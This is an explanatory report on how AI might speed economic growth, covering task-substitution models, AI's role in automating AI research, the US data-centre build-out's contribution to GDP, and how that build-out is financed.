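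$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$ and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Below one, the inner exponent is negative, so when a task's output becomes infinite its term in the sum falls to zero. The size of each term, as a proportion of the sum, is also that task's share of spending. If AI makes tasks with a spending share $s$ almost free, the sum therefore shrinks to $1-s$ of its old value, and output rises by a limited factor:

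$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

If AI makes a fifth of the economy's tasks almost free, output rises by 25% when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output rises by 10%, which adds about one percentage point to annual growth if the change takes a decade.

The same formula implies that infinite free software would raise American GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, because software makes up about 2% of GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider making half of all labour, which accounts for a third of GDP, infinitely productive. This is meant to represent everything a remote worker could do with a computer. GDP then rises by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5.

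These figures understate the full gain because the formula assumes that output in the rest of the economy stays the same. When AI does a fifth of the work, the people and equipment that used to do it can move to the other four fifths. If they are equally productive there, those tasks produce 25% more. Total output then rises by about 38% (1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375) at an elasticity of 0.3, and by 56% at 0.5. The gain is still limited, but spread over ten years it would add 3 to 5 percentage points a year to growth, many times what Acemoglu expects.

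Workers' ability to change jobs matters even more when AI does almost everything. Suppose people still do tasks that make up 5% of spending, such as calming a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten. If no one else can move into those jobs, the formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output. If everyone else could move into them and do them equally well, the rise would be about 72-fold. Over fifty years, those rises equal annual growth of 2.6% and nearly 9%. Most accountants would probably not make good kindergarten teachers, so the actual rise should be somewhere between the two. Output could therefore grow very fast for several decades even with a permanent bottleneck.

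### Jones's weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". His main example is the computer. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI could speed up growth, but he expects the large gains to come late, because the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated first.

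In their history of American automation, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later TFP growth. For AI, this means that the number of new tasks it can take over matters more than how well it writes code.

They then simulate the future, with AI helping to produce both goods and ideas. If automation continues as in the past, growth rises slowly, and by 2060 incomes are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk, Jones updated the figures for annual growth by 2040 to 13% in the fast case and 2.3% in the slow one.

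Even in the slow case, growth eventually approaches 19% a year if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking towards zero, though this takes more than a century. The fast case already looks too fast, because its growth starts at 4.2% in the March version, about twice the recent growth in American output per hour.

The historical figures are also less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks were automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If automation went half as fast as the tool's figures imply, that gap falls to 0.1 points. The general argument about weak links still holds, but the dates in the simulations deserve little trust.

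*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to these bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues include them and still get explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Both sides therefore need to know how fast that happens. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Jones and Korinek, who is one of Davidson's co-authors, have since left academia for jobs at the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. Neither camp is therefore independent of the industry.

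### Energy, experiments and construction

An economy growing at 30% a year needs a lot of physical material. Even if each unit of output needed 3% less energy every year, energy use would rise by about 26% a year and double in three years. A large power station or transmission line often takes longer than that to plan and build. Growth could still be fast if robots became good enough to put up solar panels and make more robots.

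Research often has to wait for physical experiments too. If a project consists of six months of analysis and six months of laboratory work, an AI that does the analysis instantly only doubles the speed. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Better simulations can replace some experiments, and cheap AI labour can run many at once, which can reduce these delays. Even so, the delays make medicine and materials slower to accelerate than mathematics or software, where a computer can check the answer.

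Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect compute and robots to become the slowest-growing essential input once AI can do all the thinking. The share of income going to the owners of this capital would then approach 100%. The supply of compute and robots would limit how fast output can grow, but growth would not fall back to 2%, because machines can make more machines. Land and minerals are harder to expand and could become the constraint later.

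### How much research AI does now

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, as Fortune (2026) reports. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The effect on research is probably much smaller. If coding took up half of an engineer's time, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole job about 1.8 times as fast.

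OpenAI's agents are also taking on longer work, though people still choose the research directions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours alone in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. All these figures come from OpenAI itself.

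In September 2026, while calling for a slowdown in AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI's role in building its successors had sharply sped up progress. He can see unpublished data and newer models, but he has a commercial interest in how capable those models appear.

AI can speed up research sharply even if it can't yet replace researchers. At Anthropic, people can pick a promising idea and have agents write the code and run the experiments, which may speed up the company a great deal. To test whether a model could also find the idea by itself, one could ask it for a training method as good as one that people recently invented and the model has not seen. A failure would be weak evidence about how much AI helps researchers who already have an idea.

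TasteVal tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight problems in AI development, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of 24 human experts with less than half the computing power. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results did not speed up in the same way, doubling only every 14.6 months. Clark now thinks AI could start building its own successors in 2027, but TasteVal supplied the problems, so it did not test whether a model can decide what is worth studying.

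*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research work within a few years, and possibly all of it. OpenAI's figures make automating most of it plausible. The difference between most and all could matter enormously because, under the weak-link argument, the last tasks left to humans would limit the pace of research.

### Measurements that would separate the two views

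The most direct measurement is the return to research effort. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of research for every eight hours of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the company would have about four times the research effort of its staff alone, and its algorithms should be improving much faster than before it had agents. If they aren't, either an agent's day is worth much less than a person's or ideas are quickly becoming harder to find.

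Growth in compute makes it hard to measure how much AI agents speed up research. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but agent use and the supply of compute had both increased. A company could separate the two effects by randomly assigning teams to work with or without the newest agents, on the same compute budget, and comparing their results after several months. METR's pilot did this for two models on a single eight-hour task. A longer version would also show whether the gain lasts once the easy improvements run out.

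Data on how researchers spend their time would show where the bottlenecks are. If AI handles the coding while people spend a growing share of their time choosing problems, checking results or waiting for experiments, progress will slow unless AI learns to do those things too. If agents start taking over planning, which was still rare at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the case for acceleration becomes much stronger.

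In the wider economy, the elasticity can be tested by tracking spending on tasks that AI makes cheap. If the elasticity is below one, these tasks' share of GDP should shrink as their prices fall. Information technology has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of American output since 1985, despite the enormous fall in computer prices, which fits Jones's view. If prices for AI services keep collapsing and customers spend a growing share of their income on them as a result, his elasticity of 0.3 is too low. Spending on data centres should not count in this test, because it reflects what investors expect AI to earn.

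Faster growth through machines that build machines should also be visible in physical output, because the production of robots, chips and electricity would have to double every few years with few extra workers. The acceleration will take longer to detect in GDP. In Jones's May simulations, growth in 2030 is 7.3% a year in the fast case and still close to 2% in the slow one, a gap large enough that it could show up in a year or two of ordinary national statistics.

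## The American data-centre build-out in the growth figures

Spending on data centres shows up in GDP as soon as it happens, while faster research could take years to do so. Economists still disagree about how much of recent American growth this spending explains. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. In January 2026 Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. Both used the same national accounts, and most of the gap between their estimates comes from how they treated imports. Much of the rest comes from differences in the period and the spending they covered.

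### What a $10 billion data centre adds

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

Here $C$ is household consumption, $I$ is investment, $G$ is government purchases, $X$ is exports and $M$ is imports. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre in Ohio, and 75% of the money goes on equipment from abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7.5 billion, so

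$$\Delta\text{GDP} = 10 - 7.5 = \$2.5\text{ billion}$$

That $2.5 billion is the American part of the project, including the concrete, the wiring and the electricians' wages. The foreign servers have no net effect on GDP because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports. News reports often describe imports as a drag on growth, which is misleading for this reason.

The 75% is an estimate. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts computing equipment at about two thirds of the cost of a large AI campus, and buildings and power supply at the rest. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) assumes that close to 90% of computers are imported, but only about 10% of construction. Together, these figures give an import share of 63%, at which the same $10 billion would add about $3.7 billion to GDP.

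Economists calculate a spending category's contribution to GDP growth by multiplying its share of GDP by its growth rate. If spending on data centres equals 1% of GDP and grows by 40% in a year, it contributes 0.4 percentage points to growth before imports are subtracted.

### How much companies are spending

Furman estimates that Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. That is already a larger share of the economy than the telecom and fibre boom of the late 1990s. Some of this spending would have happened without AI, because offices always need new computers. The amount above the 2015 to 2022 trend is about 1.3% of GDP.

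Company accounts also show a steep rise. The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of over $800 billion for 2026. These totals include data centres in other countries and spending unrelated to AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve, points out that at the end of 2025 servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, which also includes its warehouses. But these companies also lease more and more of their data centres, and their capital expenditure may leave out the leased ones.

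The largest figures are projections. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, and that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. This construction, together with work on later projects, would take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025, a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways or highways when it was building them. American companies would have to spend considerably more than they do now.

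One widely read figure is wrong. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, published after the November 2026 elections, says Federal Reserve researchers estimated that AI-related spending made up roughly 20% of American GDP over the preceding year. In an economy of about $31 trillion, that would be $6.2 trillion, more than seven times Furman's total and more than all American private investment. The article appears to refer to the note by Soto and colleagues, which estimates how much AI-related spending contributed to GDP growth and gives no such share of GDP. The article probably should have said 20% of GDP growth, since that is well within the range of published estimates.

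### From 92% to "basically zero"

Furman's 92% figure was arithmetically correct. Investment in computing equipment and software made up only about 4% of GDP, but it was growing very fast. GDP grew at an annual rate of about 1.6% in the first half of 2025, and this investment contributed roughly 1.5 percentage points, so without it growth would have been 0.1%.

The percentage was so high partly because the rest of the economy was weak. GDP shrank in the first quarter, when businesses rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect. If the economy had grown by 4%, the same 1.5 points would have been 37% of growth.

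Shares of growth are also misleading because they can add up to more than 100%. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), an anonymous repost of market commentary, gives a breakdown that does add up to the official total. Consumption contributed 2.78 points, fixed investment 2.10, inventories 1.64 and government 0.97, while net exports subtracted 3.21. Because net exports were negative, the shares of the other components add up to 175% of growth, with consumption at 65%, fixed investment at 49%, inventories at 38% and government at 23%.

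The main problem with the 92% figure is that it doesn't subtract imports. The Council of Economic Advisers reported that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the same half-year, and its figure appears to have the same problem. Investment in computing equipment and software was about 4% of GDP and growing by 28% a year, which adds 1.1 percentage points to growth before imports are subtracted. The Council's figure is higher than that, so it can't have subtracted much.

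The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) covers the first nine months of 2025 and adds research and development and data-centre construction. CFO Dive reports that its total was 0.97 percentage points, or 39% of growth, compared with 0.81 points from technology investment in 2000. Hannah Rubinton, who co-wrote the analysis, told the Washington Post that 39% was probably the maximum, because it includes software, computers and research unrelated to AI. In The Spokesman-Review's version of the story, *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, she concluded that AI is not "propping up the economy".

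Subtracting imports reduces these figures a lot. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, three economists at the Bank of Italy, do this for the same nine months in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). They estimate that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. Their after-imports estimates for the second and third quarters are 0.6 and 0.2 points. They put the average contribution at around 20% of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures come to about 15%.

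Estimates for the whole of 2025 are similar or lower. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, puts the contribution at roughly 0.3 points and expects about the same for 2026, according to CBS News. Joseph Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, gets 0.2 points out of total growth of 2.2%. Hatzius's "basically zero" is not far below these figures, and in September 2025 his bank had already estimated that AI had added only about 0.1 points a year to measured growth since 2022, as Fortune (2025) reported.

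The contribution also varies widely from quarter to quarter, because a large shipment of servers can arrive in one quarter and go into service in the next. Soto and colleagues add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. The result was 0.14 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, after subtracting 0.61 for imports from a gross 0.75, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.73 points, about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth.

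Those Federal Reserve figures are probably somewhat too high. Some imported computers go to households, so Soto and colleagues subtract only a fraction of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. But servers, which households don't buy, have driven the recent surge in computer imports. The total also includes ordinary business software and power lines that serve factories.

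| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, September 2025 | First half of 2025 | No | About 1.5 points (92%) |
| Council of Economic Advisers | First half of 2025 | Apparently not | 1.3 points |
| St. Louis Fed | First nine months of 2025 | No | 0.97 points (39%) |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | 0.2 to 0.6 points (about 20%) |
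| Capital Economics | 2025 | Unclear | 0.3 points |
| Politano | 2025 | Yes | 0.2 points |
| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius) | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | In part | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | In part | 0.73 points |

One reasonable objection to the low estimates is that they subtract imports. Politano notes that economists rarely do this when they calculate what one part of the economy adds to growth. Consumer spending looks stronger than AI investment partly because its usual figure still includes imported goods such as sofas and phones. He makes an exception for AI because so much of the equipment comes from abroad. Subtracting imports is sensible if the question is how much AI investment adds to American output, but it makes comparisons with consumer spending unfair unless imports are subtracted there too.

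The official statistics may also miss some American output. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan, and much of the price of a finished server is Nvidia's profit. If the accounts record the server as an import at its full price but miss the matching export of American design, measured GDP will be too low. Carpinelli and colleagues mention this risk, and Goldman Sachs tried to correct for such gaps using company revenues. It estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the economy since 2022, of which measured GDP included only $45 billion. Even the larger figure is only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

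The build-out most plausibly contributed 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, or about 5% to 20% of the total. The share has probably risen since. Wells Fargo estimated in September 2026 that AI spending, after subtracting imports, accounted for about a quarter of growth over the previous year, as reported in Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth* (2026).

### Furman's simulation

All of these estimates are sums of figures from the national accounts. They can't show how large the economy would have been without the build-out, because the workers and money it used would have gone somewhere else. In November 2026 Furman tried to estimate this with FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets.

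He started with the spending above trend, which began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it went on imports. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates gradually when output exceeds what the economy can sustain or when inflation rises. Households and firms base their expectations on past patterns in the data rather than on guesses about what AI will be able to do.

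| Scenario | Date | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-out alone | Third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Build-out and stock-market gains | Third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Build-out alone, steady at 1.6% of GDP | End of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Build-out alone, growing by another 0.5% of GDP a year | End of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

These are effects on the level of GDP. Spread over the nine quarters since mid-2024, 0.3% adds a little over 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and 0.6% adds nearly 0.3 points. The man who produced the 92% figure has ended up close to the low estimates, but he was already cautious in 2025, when he guessed that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have made up for about half of the lost growth.

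The result for the build-out alone is close to that of the simple import calculation, which gives a quarter of 1.3%, or 0.325%. Construction workers spend their wages, which raises GDP further, but higher interest rates reduce other spending. In the model, these effects seem to roughly cancel out.

Rising share prices matter as much to growth as the construction, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics thinks the stock market's effect is larger than that of construction, adding about 0.5% to growth in 2026 alone, although his figure covers gains in all shares. The next section covers what happens if those gains disappear.

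Furman says this is only one model. He thinks the true import share may be above 75%, which would make the effect smaller. But he leaves out software, counting only computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings. Carpinelli and colleagues found that software contributed about as much to investment growth as hardware did in the first half of 2025. American programmers write much of that software, so including the part that belongs to AI, whose size is unknown, would raise his estimate.

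He also leaves out anything that AI or the new data centres produce. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect on productivity is small so far, and they attribute most of the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. But a finished data centre also earns money from customers. Payments by households for a chatbot, or by foreign companies for American computing power, count directly towards GDP, while an American insurer's payment for the same chatbot does not, because the chatbot is then an input to insurance.

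Carpinelli and colleagues expect these sales to add about as much to GDP as the investment itself. They calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Running it costs around $0.2 million, so a fully used rack would pay for itself in less than a year. That seems too optimistic for the whole industry. The three largest cloud businesses earned about $350 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2025, probably most of it from services other than AI. The five largest spenders invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Quoted rental prices are also higher than large customers usually pay.

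### What the build-out displaces

American unemployment in 2026 is about as low as the Federal Reserve thinks it can sustainably go, so new data centres tend to take workers away from other projects rather than employ people who are out of work. Inflation is also above the Fed's target, so extra demand from AI leads to higher interest rates, which hurt industries that depend on borrowing, above all housing. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, reported from early figures that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 8% in the first quarter of 2026, its fifth quarterly fall in a row. It was still falling in the third quarter.

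Furman finds that spending on non-residential building other than data centres and power also fell over the past year, by 13% after adjusting for costs. Factory construction fell by 22%, and office and warehouse construction by 13% each. Private investment outside the build-out fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. That drop is about half as large as the above-trend spending on AI.

Data centres do not explain all of this. Government subsidies for chip plants had pushed factory construction unusually high after 2022, so some decline was likely, and working from home had already reduced the demand for offices. The fall in office building may even have freed electricians to work on data centres. Builders' wages should be rising quickly wherever data centres are going up if the projects are pulling workers away from other sites, but should look much like wages elsewhere if they are mostly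 hiring people who would otherwise be idle.

Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research warned in August 2025 that competition for builders from data-centre projects could make it harder to build homes (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*). The evidence on prices is stronger. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and other data-centre inputs have become more expensive, as has software, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation, so part of the cost of the boom falls on other buyers, such as schools that need new laptops.

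Data centres also compete with other users for electricity. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes. Until new power stations and transmission lines are ready, a large new customer can push up prices for everyone on the same grid, and some factories and households respond by using less. Construction of power facilities, including for oil and gas, rose by 6% over the past year, and Furman thinks some of that is probably for data centres.

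The displacement is also visible in trade. AI-related products rose from 15% of American imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited by Axios. Yet Furman finds that the overall trade balance is roughly unchanged, because the deficit in everything else has shrunk.

### Local opposition after the November 2026 elections

Data centres are unpopular with many people who live near them, and the Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections of November 2026. Economists and investors now expect construction to become slower and more expensive but not to stop, CBS News reports. Some opponents want a moratorium on new construction and others propose milder restrictions, but projects that already have permits are likely to go ahead.

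Allison Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, told CBS that slowing the build-out would slow growth. The direct effect would probably be small. If local opposition prevented a tenth of the above-trend spending, or about $44 billion a year (roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt campus), American GDP would be about 0.03% lower, by the ratio in Furman's simulation. Most of the cancelled spending would have gone to foreign suppliers, and some of the builders would find other work.

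The effect would be much larger in the county that turned the project down. It would lose construction jobs for a few years and tax revenue for much longer, but it would avoid the noise and some of the pressure on its power grid. Developers may build the same data centre in another state, in which case national GDP would hardly change. The national loss could be larger if so many states refused that AI companies ran short of compute, because the country would then also lose some of whatever AI adds to productivity.

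## Who pays for the build-out, and what a fall in AI investment would do

For years Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid for their data centres with spare cash from advertising, online shopping and software. If a project failed, their shareholders bore the loss. The projects now cost more than that cash can cover, so the companies also borrow, lease and sell shares. A fall in AI investment would now hurt lenders, pension savers and foreign suppliers as well as shareholders.

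### How Van Nieuwerburgh gets to $10.3 trillion

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, expects the United States to invest 3.6% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, a total of $10.3 trillion. He estimates the cost at $41 billion per gigawatt, based on a 200-megawatt campus that needs about $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment.

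He then multiplies the cost per gigawatt by the capacity developers plan to build. The 183 gigawatts he expects by 2032 would cost about $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion is presumably early spending on a further 118 gigawatts that would open later.

The cost of a campus is fairly well known, but the list of projects is much less certain, because developers can announce a data centre long before they have the money or the power for it. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the total at $8.2 trillion. An October version cut the September figure to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). The October figure, which would be about 3.2% of GDP a year, allows for cancelled and downsized projects and leaves out later proposals.

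Even the lower figure is a larger share of GDP than any earlier American infrastructure boom took. Railways took 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*. The interstate highways and the telecom boom of the 1990s each took a little over 1%, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. But most of the AI figure is a projection, while the railway figure is actual spending. Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment to reach 1.9% of GDP in 2026, still less than the railways took, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

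AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much faster than railway track. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes it lasts six years, so once the country has $6 trillion of it, replacing it would cost $1 trillion a year before anyone added capacity. The railway and telecom booms both ended in crashes, but the tracks and cables stayed useful for decades. After an AI crash, the buildings and grid connections would keep some of their value, but the chips would lose theirs within a few years.

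### From company profits to other people's money

Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying its running costs. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the largest technology firms had already passed this point in the third quarter of 2025, though a single quarter can be unusual. Their existing businesses still pay for most of the spending. EconoTimes reports a projected gap of $93.4 billion for five cloud companies in 2026, when they are likely to spend over $800 billion.

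Bonds are the simplest way to fill the gap. The hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of them in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion in 2026. These bonds are fairly safe for lenders because the whole company has to repay them. If one of Microsoft's data centres stands empty, Microsoft can still pay its bondholders with money from Office subscriptions.

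The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers would need $2.9 trillion for extra computing between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside investors. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the bank expected debt to cover about 40% of the total, with $800 billion from private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks), $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from loans that banks package and sell to investors. Private credit often depends on a single project.

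Borrowing against the buildings is much heavier than the 40% average. Hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money and let outsiders finance the property, often with debt covering 70% to 80% of the cost. If a building is 80% debt-financed and loses 20% of its value, the owners lose everything they put in, and the lenders bear any further loss.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Companies can also keep the borrowing off their balance sheets. Meta's Hyperion project will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion, which probably covers the buildings and power but not the chips. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, so debt pays for about 90% of the project.

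Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under five leases of four years each. The lenders wanted a tenant until 2049, when the debt falls due, while Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. As a compromise, Meta guaranteed an agreed minimum price for the property. If Meta doesn't renew, the venture puts the property up for sale, and Meta pays any shortfall below that minimum.

Meta will have to pay either more rent or what it owes under the guarantee, but American accounting rules let it keep both off its balance sheet for now. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which was not on their balance sheets.

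Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The higher rate adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta pays through higher rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it like a software company and a lot of visible debt and property could lower its share price.

He has compared the opacity of such structures to the mortgage finance that preceded the 2008 crisis. The comparison fits the complexity of the financing better than it fits the borrowers. Many subprime mortgages went to households that were likely to struggle with the payments, whereas Meta is among the most profitable companies in the world. A closer parallel is that lenders who plan to sell their loans have less reason to check them carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader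 that lenders are starting to make data-centre mortgages in order to sell them.

### Share sales and circular deals

AI developers without large older businesses depend more on selling shares. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $86.2 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. In September, Anthropic was preparing a public offering that could be as large, while OpenAI had ruled one out for 2026. Venture capitalists invested more than $400 billion in American start-ups between January and June, nearly all of it for AI. Gulf sovereign wealth funds also invest in these developers.

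Some of the money comes from the developers' suppliers, an arrangement known as circular financing. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips. If both companies invest the full amount, their $15 billion could pay for half of that purchase.

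Such deals aren't necessarily a sign of trouble. Anthropic also has paying customers, and a supplier with spare cash may reasonably back a fast-growing buyer. But circular financing makes demand look stronger than it is. When Nvidia's investment comes back as an order, Nvidia's sales rise even though nobody outside the deal has paid for anything. Circular financing also concentrates risk. If businesses stopped paying for Claude, Microsoft would lose a large customer, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and both companies' shares in Anthropic would lose value.

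### How much revenue would justify the spending

Van Nieuwerburgh's October model puts the revenue that American AI capacity built by 2032 would eventually need at $3.55 trillion a year. A simplified calculation comes close to this figure. An investor who wants a return $r$ on equipment that lasts $n$ years needs an annual payment of

$$\text{payment} = \text{cost} \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

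About two thirds of the $9 trillion, or $6 trillion, goes on computing equipment. At a 10% return over six years, the formula gives 23% of the cost, or $1.38 trillion a year. If the remaining $3 trillion buys buildings and power systems that last 25 years (an assumption for this example), they add $0.33 trillion a year, bringing the cash needed to $1.71 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that half of revenue is left after running costs, so customers would have to pay about $3.4 trillion a year.

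The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they last three years instead of six, his requirement rises to $5.7 trillion. If only a third of revenue is left after running costs, the requirement is $5.38 trillion.

Other estimates differ mainly in what they cover. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the major AI companies would need $2 trillion a year in revenue by the early 2030s if they kept investing at this level, which he thinks very unlikely. The consultancy Bain puts the worldwide figure at $6 trillion by 2031. According to The National's *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (2026), Bain expects annual spending of $1.5 trillion and assumes this will be a quarter of revenue, as it is for cloud providers. If AI companies could sustain spending half their revenue, the figure would fall to $3 trillion.

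The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. The table shows how fast that revenue would have to grow to meet each target.

| Estimate | Revenue needed each year | Covers | Annual growth needed from $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | $2 trillion by the early 2030s | Major AI companies | About 65%, if the deadline is 2032 |
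| Van Nieuwerburgh (October) | $3.55 trillion for capacity built by 2032 | United States | About 80%, if the deadline is 2032 |
| Bain | $6 trillion by 2031 | World | About 127% |

These growth rates are too high in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic are not the whole industry. Google sells its own models, and Meta uses AI to sell more advertising. But adding the cloud companies' AI sales to the total would count some money twice, since OpenAI spends part of what its customers pay on renting computers from Microsoft or Oracle.

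Falling prices make the revenue targets harder to reach. If the quality-adjusted price of AI keeps halving each year, as it has in the OECD's index, revenue can grow by 80% a year only if customers buy 3.6 times as much AI each year as they did the year before. Chinese competitors with cheaper models could push prices down further. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the current capacity shortage keeps prices high, but that they may not stay high once the data centres now under construction open.

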